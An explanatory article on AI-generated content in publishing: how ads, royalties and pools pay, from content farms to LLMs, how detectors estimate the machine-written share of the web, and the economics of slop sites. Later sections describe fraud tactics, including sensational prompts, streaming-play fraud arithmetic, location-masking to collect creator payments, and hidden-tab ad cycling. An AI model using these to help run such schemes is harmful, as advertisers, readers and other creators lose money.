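# AI-generated content in publishing, and whether AI could replace newsrooms

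## How publishing earns money and what cheap machine text changed

AI-generated content in publishing is text, music, narration or imagery that software makes and someone releases on a website, in an online bookshop or through a streaming service. Most of the text comes from large language models (LLMs), software trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. LLMs reached a mass audience in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, a publishable article has cost almost nothing to write, and publishers and platforms have had to cope with large volumes of mass-produced, low-quality material, which critics call AI slop.

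Why people keep publishing AI-generated material, and whether the same software could do a newsroom's work, both depend partly on who pays when someone opens a page or plays a song, and what the payment is for.

### Where the money comes from

Many free websites earn their money from programmatic advertising, in which automated auctions sell the advertising space. Suppose a reader opens a recipe. While the page loads, the publisher's software offers the empty space to an exchange, with some details about the page and the reader. Software acting for many advertisers bids within a fraction of a second, and the highest bidder's ad appears beside the recipe, often without anyone at the advertiser having chosen that website. The advertiser's payment passes through the bidding platform and the exchange to the publisher, and each intermediary keeps a cut.

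The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, tracks where its participants' money goes. ANA (2026) estimated that transaction costs took 27.2% of programmatic spending in the second quarter of 2026. Only 45.1% of the spending bought ads that were measurable, visible on the screen, free of fraud and on sites that exist for some purpose other than carrying ads. Publishers measure their income from these ads as revenue per thousand views, or what they earn for every thousand times readers open a page. The auction pays for views regardless of whether the content is any good. At a hypothetical $5 per thousand, a page with 200 views earns $1.

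Newspaper subscribers pay by the month or year and may never open most of the stories, so the publisher's subscription income depends on whether they still think the paper as a whole is worth having when it is time to renew.

A royalty is a share of each sale that the seller pays to the author. Amazon's *Earn more with us*, written for self-publishing authors, lists royalties of 70% or 35% of the list price for e-books and up to 60% for print. At the 70% rate, a $4.99 e-book earns its author about $3.49 per sale, less a delivery charge. Listing a book is free, even if it never sells.

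The fourth arrangement is a pool, in which many creators share one sum according to use. The main example in books is Amazon's reading subscription, which the company renamed from Kindle Unlimited to Kindle Plus in October 2026 without changing the rules or the $11.99 monthly price (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). Amazon sets the size of a fund each month and pays authors by their share of all the pages that subscribers read, counting only the first time a subscriber reads a given page (*Royalties in Kindle+*). Amazon reports that authors earned $67.0 million from the programme for June 2026. Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts* lists a rate of about 0.43 cents a page for June 2025, so a reader who finished a 300-page novel that month earned its author about $1.29.

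Music services work much the same way. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of its music revenue into royalties and has no fixed rate per play. An artist with 1% of a country's streams in a month earns 1% of the recording royalties there. In an example from ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, $7 of a listener's $10 subscription goes to rights holders, so a single play in the month is worth $7, but 700 plays are worth a cent each. Tens of millions of tracks with between 1 and 1,000 streams a year used to earn an average of three cents a month, which together came to $40 million a year. In April 2024, Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks below 1,000 streams. The company also warns that spam tactics such as mass uploading can "dilute the royalty pool".

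### Expensive once, cheap afterwards

Two kinds of cost matter for everything that follows. First-copy cost is the cost of finding out and writing a story once, before any copies go out. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more item. (For a newspaper website the extra item is usually another copy of the same story. For a bulk publisher it is another article, and that is the cost that LLMs brought down.)

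News has a high first-copy cost. In a made-up example, a local paper hears that the town council has given a road-repair contract to a company owned by a councillor's brother. A reporter spends 60 hours at $35 an hour, or $2,100, reading contracts, requesting records and calling the company, the losing bidders and the councillor. An editor and a lawyer add $700 and the records office charges $200, so the first copy costs $3,000. Sending it to one more phone costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so the story costs $3 per reader with 1,000 readers and 3 cents with 100,000.

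A rival site then retells the story. Copyright protects the paper's wording but not the facts, so the retelling takes half an hour of someone's time or a few cents of LLM use. The rival also doesn't pay for the two other tips the reporter chased that month, which came to nothing and aren't included in the $3,000.

The reporter perhaps spent four of those 60 hours typing. Cheap machine text saves the paper some of those four hours, which is useful but not transformative, while it saves the rival nearly all of its work. Whether software can also shorten the other 56 hours depends on what the reporter does in them.

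### What a newsroom does besides writing

Most of the 56 hours, and much of the editor's time, go on work that a reader never sees on the page:

- A newsroom finds stories. Somebody has to notice the contract, or be the person whom an annoyed council clerk decides to ring.
- It obtains information, from documents, interviews, observation and people who would prefer not to talk.
- It checks what it has obtained. The company may belong to a different man with the same surname.
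- It decides what matters: whether the contract deserves the front page, three paragraphs or nothing, and what to leave uncovered that week so that the reporter has the time.
- It answers for errors. A named editor publishes the correction, takes the councillor's angry call and, if it comes to that, appears in court.

Original reporting means obtaining and checking information that nobody has yet published. It is the expensive part of publishing news, and outsiders look for signs of it to tell a real outlet from a fake one. *Lessons learned*, a Harvard Chan School guide for health communicators, advises readers to look for details about a site's leadership, funding and ethical practices, and then for quotations from reputable, identifiable sources.

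### Content farms, templates and language models

Bulk publishing is older than LLMs. Around 2010 the best-known bulk publisher was Demand Media, a US company that critics called a content farm, meaning a publisher that puts out large volumes of cheap material to earn advertising money (or, in some cases, to spread a message). Discover, quoting a 2009 Wired article, described an algorithm that analyzed nearly a terabyte of searches, traffic patterns and keyword prices to work out what people wanted to know and how much advertisers would pay. Freelancers then wrote the pieces. According to CBS News' *Gresham's Law of the Web*, the company was publishing 4,000 articles and videos a day in 2009. Its chief executive expected a million a month by the following summer, but by then the rate was only a little over 5,000 a day, or about 150,000 a month.

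That later figure comes from Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), in which Nicholas Spangler, a reporter laid off by the Miami Herald, describes working forty hours for the company. The site offered around 270,000 topics at a time, including how to set up a pony ride with no ponies, and mostly paid $3 to $15 for each. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and paid $15. He spoke to no doctors, relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company, and thought the article might be wrong. When he asked his old editor at the Herald whether his work for the site would get him rehired, she read it and said, "I don't see any real reporting here." Spangler made $360 in the forty hours, or $9 an hour, while a faster colleague who had written some 7,000 pieces could make $60 an hour.

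Demand Media avoided news because news is, in Spangler's words, "expensive to produce and perishable", whereas a how-to page can earn money for years. The company projected that each dollar it spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008 would return $1.58. But it lost $22 million in 2009, and 45% of that year's revenue came from a side business registering web addresses. It also depended on Google's search rankings. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking system in an update codenamed Panda, which Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) called the company's "moment of reckoning".

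The next step was template software, which needed no writer for each story but covered a narrower range of subjects. In *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford announced in 2014 that the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, would automate most of its reports on American companies' earnings. Zacks, an investment research firm, supplied the figures. Software from Automated Insights put them into a story structure that AP journalists had helped to design, and produced 150 to 300 words within seconds. AP had been writing about 300 of these stories a quarter by hand and expected to reach as many as 4,400. By January 2015 it was producing more than 3,000, according to White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. AP also already formatted most of its sports results and statistics automatically from a data feed, and was considering automated match stories for sports with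 smaller audiences.

Accuracy turned out to be manageable, since a template repeats its mistakes and an engineer can fix each one for good. In an interview published by Talking Biz News, the AP editor Philana Patterson said that testing had turned up a fair number of errors but that mistakes had since become rare. A template can only report what is in its data feed, so it can report that profit fell by 12% but not that the chief executive sounded evasive on the call with investors. AP left that kind of work to its reporters. It said it was cutting no jobs and that reporters would now cover what the numbers meant, listen to earnings calls, cultivate sources and look for exclusives.

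LLMs removed the need for both the freelancer and the table of figures. From a sentence or two in ordinary language, an LLM can write a recipe, a novel, a product review or something in the form of a news report. For the report to be true, the LLM needs the facts, either from its training text or from material that somebody supplies. Without them, it may write a fluent story about an event that never happened. An AI agent, which is an LLM set up to carry out a series of steps by itself, such as searching, writing and publishing, can also gather material as it goes. A few outlets, known as AI-native newsrooms, now build their whole operation around such agents.

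The first people to use the new tools in bulk did so carelessly. In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 sites in seven languages that looked mostly or entirely machine-written, as Harvard Chan School recounts. Its analysts searched for stock phrases that chatbots produce, a method bound to catch the sloppiest operators first. By June the list had grown to about 250. Battelle Media's *Come With Me on a Spin Through the Hellscape of AI-Generated News* toured them and found dead links, barely literate text and chatbot error messages standing where the headlines should have been. It judged that machine text was still too expensive to displace the people who filled ordinary made-for-advertising sites, and predicted that those sites would switch almost overnight once costs fell. (It also credited such sites with 21% of programmatic revenue. That figure is badly out of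 date: among the advertisers in its benchmark, ANA (2025) put their share at 0.39% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, though advertisers who join a transparency benchmark are probably more careful than most.)

### Two different tests

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, pointed out to Columbia Journalism Review in 2010 that Demand Media's model had a limit, because some questions are too rare for even a $3 article to earn back its cost. Cheap machine text makes it profitable to answer much rarer questions. A page about a pony ride with no ponies becomes worth publishing if a handful of people ever search for it, as does a novel that sells four copies.

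Bulk publishing requires only that text be cheap to produce and that a search engine rank it, a shopper click on it or a subscriber read a few dozen pages before giving up. Payments from advertising auctions and shared pools depend on counts of views, pages and plays, which don't fall directly when a statement is false. A bulk publisher can therefore tolerate many errors, as long as the platforms do too.

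Replacing a newsroom is harder, because a newsroom has to produce information that was not public before and give readers some reason to rely on it. A site that only retells what others have found, however well written it is, depends on the $3,000 somebody else spent on reporting. If every outlet did the same, nobody would uncover the council contract and there would be nothing to retell.

Existing newsrooms do work on both sides of the line between the two tests, so "could AI replace journalists?" is hard to answer as a single question. AP's managing editor for business news said in Colford's announcement that his staff had been spending a lot of their time "crunching numbers and rewriting information from companies". Software could do that kind of work as soon as a data feed existed, well before LLMs. An agent that reads every council agenda in a state and flags odd-looking contracts would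 take on part of a harder job, finding news, but somebody would still have to establish, for example, whether an official's brother owns the company.

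## How to measure how much published content is machine-made

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from about a tenth to about half. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count, and the rest from how they tuned and corrected their detection software.

Every study follows much the same steps. Researchers choose a population, such as every page in a web archive or only the articles published in one quarter. They draw a random sample and run each item through an AI detector, a classifier that estimates whether software wrote a text. They should then correct the result for the detector's mistakes. This measures how much machine text is published. Measuring how much of it people see requires other data, such as search rankings.

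Most recent counts use samples from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web about once a month. The archive probably holds too few pages from behind paywalls and logins, so the counts are a poor measure of machine-made content in subscription newspapers.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words, and perplexity measures how improbable it rates the words in the text. Machine text usually has low perplexity because LLMs tend to choose likely words. Binoculars, an open detector, runs two related LLMs over a text and divides its perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. The division adjusts for subjects on which any sentence would be hard to predict. A low ratio points to machine writing. Binoculars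 doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new LLM, but it can mistake human text that appears often in LLM training data for machine text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used it and classed a website that hosts the Bible as machine-written for this reason.

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, trains its classifiers on human-written texts, human-written texts edited by an LLM, and LLM-written texts. Its free version, Open Pangram, is a small LLM that the company adapted to score each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

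Detectors are less reliable on short texts. On one test set, the detector Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written 256-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) and 20% of 128-token passages.

Edited text is harder still to classify, partly because people disagree about what should count as machine-made. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current LLMs. The LLMs had supplied a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of these texts and Binoculars only 34.1%. Binoculars was wrong about the rest only if a study means to count collaborative writing as machine-made. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram's commercial detector applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so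 text lightly polished by a chatbot still counts as human writing.

Rewriting also makes machine text harder to detect, even when nobody is trying to hide it. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained detectors were close to perfect on ChatGPT answers but lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy when the answers had been translated, summarized or paraphrased with the content unchanged. This matters for news, where it is common to translate or reword somebody else's story.

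Open detectors miss text from the newest LLMs, according to He and Govindan. Commercial detectors have done better. In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the highest miss rate among three commercial detectors was 4.9%, on articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the agency generated those articles with one simple prompt, and all three LLMs in its test now have successors.

*Frontier models need only one text* reports that the best general-purpose LLMs now match trained detectors at identifying machine-written text, and that one of them costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram's commercial service. False positives become more common on newer text, although some of the supposedly human articles may be machine-written.

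### Correcting for the mistakes

Suppose a researcher runs a detector on 10,000 articles, of which 500, or 5%, are machine-written. The detector catches 95% of those, or 475, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human-written articles, or 95. That makes 570 flags, and one in six of them is wrong. If only 1% of the articles were machine-written, the same detector would flag 95 articles correctly and 99 wrongly.

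A detector's flag is therefore weak evidence about a single text when machine writing is rare. In October 2026, days after announcing the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and the review had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

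The total is easier to repair than the individual verdicts. The flagged share consists of the machine-written articles that the detector catches plus the human-written ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

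In the example, that is (5.7% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or 5%.

The formula needs two error rates, and both are easy to get wrong. Researchers can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT. Hardly any LLM text was online then, so nearly every flag must be a mistake. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On real pages archived before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those written only in English and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. If the detector in the example really flagged 4.5% of human-written articles, a researcher who corrected for 1% would report a share of 8.5% instead of 5%.

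Researchers have to measure the detection rate on texts they know to be machine-written, and testing a detector on its own training material can inflate that rate. When Visokay and colleagues left out a collection that Pangram had used to train its open model, the measured detection rate for fully machine-written English fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. In other languages it was 36.3%. They fed results like these into a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true share of machine-written content together, allows the rates to differ by language and type of site, and widens the margin of error accordingly.

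The researchers He and Govindan reduce the errors in another way, by judging whole websites. Their software scores 15 pages from a site and classifies the site by the spread of those scores. Using 15 pages per site instead of one cut the share of machine-written sites it missed from 15.2% to 1.5%, and the share of human-written sites it wrongly flagged from 0.70% to 0.12%.

### What the main counts measured

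*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US-based Pew Research Center, drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive's collection instead. The team, from Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, took 33 monthly samples up to May 2025 and retrieved the earliest saved copy of each page so that they were measuring new material.

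| Count | Population | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample with a date after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with error correction | 24% (English only: 33%) |
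| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram's commercial detector | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and list articles, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with enough prose to judge, January to July 2026 | Binoculars, 15 pages a site | 21% of sites |

All the page counts include at least some text that an LLM only edited. He and Govindan try to exclude such text and treat their figure as a lower bound.

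The share in the Pew study jumps from 10% to 35% when older pages are excluded, because pages written before LLMs can stay online for decades. But only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and a blog post is more likely to have one than a plumber's home page. Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, but this is only limited support for Pew's figure. Theirs is for pages new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers everything since late 2022, including the months when few people had started publishing with ChatGPT. Among dated pages that were new in 2026, the share was presumably above 35%.

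Graphite's figure is higher because it counts only articles, which are what bulk publishers produce. Correcting for detector error lowers it only from 50% to 49.7%, since the three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed about 1% of machine-written ones on average. The definition could make a bigger difference. Graphite counts an article as AI-generated when most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted, but it didn't test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had then rewritten. The share also varies by kind of publisher. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) puts the share of newspaper articles that are partly or wholly machine-written at 9.1%.

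The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages is harder to explain. Both teams sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and used Open Pangram. Pew didn't correct for detection errors, but that alone can't explain the difference. Pew's detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that rate, a true share of 33% would mean it had caught only 28% of the machine-written pages. Pew chose a cut-off to match Pangram's commercial detector, and Visokay and colleagues seem to have used a more sensitive one, given how many old pages it flagged. They also removed menus and dropped pages with under 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, menus included. I expect this last difference to matter a good deal, but neither study tests it.

 

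For now, a tenth and a third are both defensible estimates of the machine-made share of English web pages of any age. The differences between domains are more certain than the overall share, since both studies find about twice as large a share on .com addresses as on .org ones, and much smaller shares on .edu and .gov.

The counts also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite's machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share of the whole web has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. This is partly because a constant share of new articles can still raise the share of the total. For example, if an archive of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share reaches 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three.

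In that example, though, the growth slows each year, so a steady flow of articles can't explain a rise that is speeding up. Something else must be growing, perhaps AI use on the ordinary business pages that Graphite leaves out. The data fit that explanation, because about four-fifths of the increase came from the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

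None of these figures measures the amount of AI slop, because detectors don't assess quality. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sample and found no statistically significant link between a month's share of AI text and its share of false claims. With only 33 months to compare, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also found that pages with AI text were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

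### Who does the counting

Several of the organisations involved sell related products or services. Graphite, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* identifies as a digital marketing agency, helps companies get noticed in search engines and chatbots. Pangram sells detection software, and demand for it grows as people worry more about machine text. It also gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant to use its software, though they applied only after choosing the detector and say that the company had no role in the study.

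Nearly every count uses Pangram's software, which is a bigger problem for the evidence. When Visokay and colleagues compared two of Pangram's detectors on one test collection, the commercial version missed 36% of the texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of the texts that the open version caught. Studies that use the same company's detectors can therefore agree while missing the same texts. For this reason, Visokay and colleagues paired Open Pangram with Binoculars, which works on a different principle.

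NewsGuard counts only AI content farms, which it defines as news and information sites that publish a substantial amount of machine-written content without clearly disclosing it and that an ordinary reader would take for the work of journalists. Its count rose from 49 in May 2023 to 3,006 in March 2026, when it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month (NewsGuard, 2026). The list's public page, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, was last updated on 17 March 2026 and gives the same total. If the monthly growth has held, the list would have reached about 5,700 to 7,500 sites by December.

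Some of that growth comes from better searching, since Pangram's software has replaced searches for stock phrases and analysts now review what it finds. NewsGuard also has a commercial reason to find more of these sites, because it licenses the list to advertisers who want to keep their ads off them.

Even so, 3,006 is probably far too low. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, though his criteria may be looser than NewsGuard's. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, so a single operator can add dozens of websites to the count in a week.

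### How much of it people see

These estimates count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. To better reflect what people are likely to see, Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* uses the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. The agency classed 14% of the articles in those results as AI-generated, but only 7% of the top-ranked ones. Among articles cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity, the share was 18%.

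Correcting for detector errors matters again at such low shares. The detector in this study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). If those rates hold for search results, the corrected share is about 10% rather than 14%, and about 3% rather than 7% for first place.

The 14% comes from search results, which include articles from before ChatGPT, while Graphite's 50% is a share of new articles. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Google filters out most machine text. A fair comparison would use articles of the same age. Graphite also compared machine-written and human-written pages that appeared for the same search term, and the human-written ones tended to rank higher. But the human-written pages may also be older or belong to better-known sites, and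 Graphite warns that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor on ranking.

*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), by contrast, reports that about 10% of the sites Bing returned for how-to searches were mostly machine-written, against 4.3% of a random sample of the web, and found no significant evidence that those sites ranked lower. In a larger test from February to August 2025, He and Govindan put the share at 13.6%, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. Content farms have long targeted how-to questions, so these searches probably return more machine-written text than most. In Graphite's Google sample, the detector rated only 4.7% of news articles as more than 90% AI.

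Links between sites are another rough guide to which pages people see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that estimates how often someone clicking links at random would land on each site. In August 2026, machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group. Someone following links at random would therefore see less of it than someone opening archived pages at random. Real readers don't choose pages either way, and none of these researchers had records of which pages people opened.

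## How to work out whether mass-produced content pays

A mass-produced article pays if it earns more than it cost to make and distribute. If articles earn $2 per thousand views, for example, one that cost $30 needs 15,000 views to break even, and one that cost 2 cents needs 10.

A bulk publisher can profit even if most of its articles never find those 10 readers. Suppose one article in 1,000 draws 50,000 views and the other 999 draw none. The hit earns $100, so the average is 10 cents an article. If each article costs 2 cents to produce, the batch costs $20 and the publisher keeps $80. At that cost, one hit in 5,000 articles is enough to break even. If each article costs $30, the batch costs $30,000, and 300 of the 1,000 articles would have to be hits for the publisher to break even.

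Volume also makes the income steadier. If every article has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a hit, a publisher with 1,000 articles has a 37% chance of getting no hits. With 10,000 articles, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a search engine that demotes a website demotes all of its articles together, which is a good reason to run many websites.

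### Putting real prices into the sum

Advertisers pay by the impression, which is one showing of one ad. In the first quarter of 2026 they paid an average of $3.58 per thousand impressions in open auctions, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), and sellers received roughly 72% of what advertisers spent. A publisher would therefore receive about $2.60 per thousand impressions, and about three times that per thousand views of a page with three ads.

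A new site full of machine text probably earns less than the average, which includes streaming television and established publishers. Prices also change a lot. MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* gave an average of $1.21 per thousand impressions for January 2023. For a page with one or two ads, $2 per thousand views is a reasonable guess.

The best cost figures come from AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites run by one group. The operators left their prompts and code readable in the sites' pages, according to DoubleVerify's *Inside an AI Slop Factory*. They had told an LLM to open with "the most sensational or shocking points" and to put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). The articles were slideshows of up to 56 slides, and the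 AI-generated images cost 4 cents a slide, or $2.24 for the longest slideshows, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions*. The longest slideshows therefore cost about a hundred times as much as the 2-cent article, and nearly all of that was for pictures.

They could still pay quickly. Each slide had room for eight ads, so a reader who clicked through all 56 saw at least 448, and more if the ads refreshed. At $2.60 per thousand, 448 ads earn $1.16, so two such readers cover the cost of the article. Covering it would take 22 readers if they gave up after five slides, and about 215 if the ads also sold for a tenth of the average price.

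The network's total revenue was probably modest. DoubleVerify counted tens of millions of impressions, which would have cost advertisers between about $36,000 and $350,000 at the average open-auction price. The "millions" in PPC Land's headline would require much higher prices or many more impressions.

### The costs that the sum leaves out

A website has to last long enough to earn back its price. In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media spent $365.63 on an automated news site, built by a freelancer, that used ChatGPT to plagiarize other outlets' stories. It published 53 articles in one day. At a profit of 8 cents an article, as in the example above, the site would have to publish about 4,570 articles to recover that money, which would take 86 days at 53 articles a day. If Google demoted the site after two months, the owner would lose money.

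People who build their own sites can lose them sooner and still break even. The operator of Listicler, which publishes product recommendations written with the LLM Claude, reports on longform.social that the domain cost $20 and hosting costs $5 a month. Total spending was about $40, not counting an AI subscription the operator already had, so 500 articles making 8 cents' profit each would cover it.

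Listicler's main difficulty was distribution. Its operator had been adding two to five pages a day, then published more than 600 at once, hoping to earn commission on the products they recommended. Within three days, the site's appearances in Google results fell from over 10,000 a day to 50 or 60. This is only one site, and the operator acknowledges that bad timing may have contributed. But if the new pages caused the drop, they cost the business far more than the money spent producing them.

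Some operators buy an existing audience. Press Gazette's *Google promises Discover fix as more fake AI stories top rankings* reports that a common method is to take over a lapsed domain that search engines already index. One of the AutoBait sites had been connected to a financial blogger who died.

Others pay for visitors directly. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertised AI companions and sent anyone who clicked to pages of paid search results and AI-generated articles. Together they drew more than 2 million visits a month in early 2026. When visitors cost money, the cost of producing the article hardly matters. If each visitor costs 1 cent, the site must earn more than $10 per thousand visits, which is hard with one ad on the page. With eight ads on each of five slides, the site can earn that much even at a tenth of the average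 ad price, which is why sites that buy traffic tend to fill their pages with ads.

Finally, a platform may close the account before paying out. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that three platforms, Medium, Pixiv and Reddit, explicitly prohibit users from earning money on AI-generated content. DeviantArt may refund buyers when a seller hasn't labelled AI artwork, and Medium allows no appeal when it punishes someone for putting AI-generated articles behind its paywall. A publisher can account for this risk by multiplying expected revenue by the chance of getting paid. With revenue of 10 cents and a cost of 2 cents, a publisher could lose the earnings from four accounts in five and still break even, if new accounts are free.

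### What known operators have earned

The largest reported figures come from Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who tracks AI-generated news sites. He told Jordaan that some of these sites earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day through Google Discover, the personalised feed of articles in Google's mobile app. Two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. According to Manach, Google's software promoted a deceptive article because people were spending a long time on it, but those readers were finding faults in it and writing complaints.

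That is about $22,000 a day. At $2 per thousand views it would take a billion views, so the site must have had many ads on each page, unusually high ad rates or a very large audience. Such sites can draw large audiences. The measurement company Médiamétrie found that the 250 AI-generated sites recommended most often reached 15 to 16 million people a month in France in December 2025, and 23 million by April.

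Output is easier to document than income. In *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms*, Brewster, Fishman and Xu (2023) counted about 8,600 articles in one week on World-Today-News.com, or more than 1,200 a day, compared with around 150 a day at the New York Times. At 8 cents' profit an article, 1,200 articles would make a profit of $96 a day, a little below the bottom of Manach's range. Nobody has published the site's accounts, and its high output doesn't prove that it earns much.

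The published earnings also come mostly from successful sites, since journalists have little reason to look into a site that earned almost nothing. Digiday reported a more ordinary estimate from DoubleVerify, that one of the companion-ad networks could take in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The operators would still have to pay for their own ads out of that.

Another way to judge profitability is to see whether people keep opening sites. They do, though perhaps more slowly than before. NewsGuard's list had reached 3,749 sites by July 2026, according to Jordaan, up from 3,006 in March. That is fewer than 200 new sites a month. NewsGuard reported a much higher rate in March, so a December forecast based on that rate is probably too high.

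Some of these sites don't need readers because they make money by selling links. Search engines treat a link to a site as a sign that it is worth reading, so businesses pay for links to improve their ranking. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* names link selling and Discover advertising as the two ways the French operators make money. Manach has found operators with more than 10,000 sites, many more than anyone would need just to publish articles. A site with 12 visitors a month may still cover its costs by selling links.

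### Bonuses, pools, fakes and sponsors

Social media platforms pay creators a share of advertising revenue or a bonus for popular posts. TikTok's scheme requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026). A threshold like that rewards people who make many cheap videos, because one viral video can qualify an account even if the others get few views.

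A creator's pay depends heavily on where the viewers live. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, cite reported YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. Large platforms typically keep 30% to 45%, according to *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026). That would leave a creator $2.75 to $4.90 per thousand American views and 55 to 70 cents per thousand Pakistani ones. Someone in a low-wage country can therefore earn far more by making videos for Americans than for a local audience.

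A video can also reach a huge audience and earn almost nothing. In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used his phone to make a fake news video about a coup in France. It drew more than 12 million views on Facebook, and President Macron's office tried and failed to get it removed. The student earned €7. At $2 per thousand views, he would have earned about $24,000. Weedon and colleagues list Burkina Faso among the countries that platforms have excluded from creator payments, and note that creators there advise using software that makes an account appear to be in Europe or North America.

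The student then began selling lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour, and at least five people got in touch within a week. One hour of teaching paid more than the 12 million views had. Much of the advice about getting rich from AI content comes from people who sell courses and earn their fees whether or not the method works for their students.

In a shared pool, the break-even point is just as low. At Amazon's rate of about 0.43 cents a page, a machine-written book that cost $1 to produce breaks even after 233 pages of reading, which may take only one subscriber. But the money comes from other authors. If a fund of $1,000 pays for 200,000 pages of reading, each page earns half a cent. If a bulk publisher's books then attract another 50,000 pages of reading, the rate falls to 0.4 cents, the publisher collects $200, and everyone else together receives $200 less. *After One-Click Video* (2026)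 describes the same effect among video creators who share a pool of advertising revenue.

On music services, most AI-generated tracks attract few real listeners. *Dream machine* (2026) cites figures from the streaming service Deezer showing that AI-generated music made up 44% of new uploads in April 2026, or about 75,000 tracks a day. By October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, but the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* reported that these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams. It also reported that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

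If a play is worth a cent, as in the earlier example, a fraudster who pays $10 for a monthly subscription and plays two-minute tracks around the clock gets 21,600 plays a month, worth $216. The service would soon notice that many plays of a single track from one account, so the fraudster needs many tracks, which AI supplies cheaply. Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams per track a year limits how thinly the fraudster can spread the plays, since one such account could get only about 260 tracks past that minimum. Li and Banks note that Spotify has also removed 75 million "spammy" tracks.

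Some websites use a similar trick. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes sites whose code cycled through the operator's pages in browser tabs that nobody was looking at, loading ads each time.

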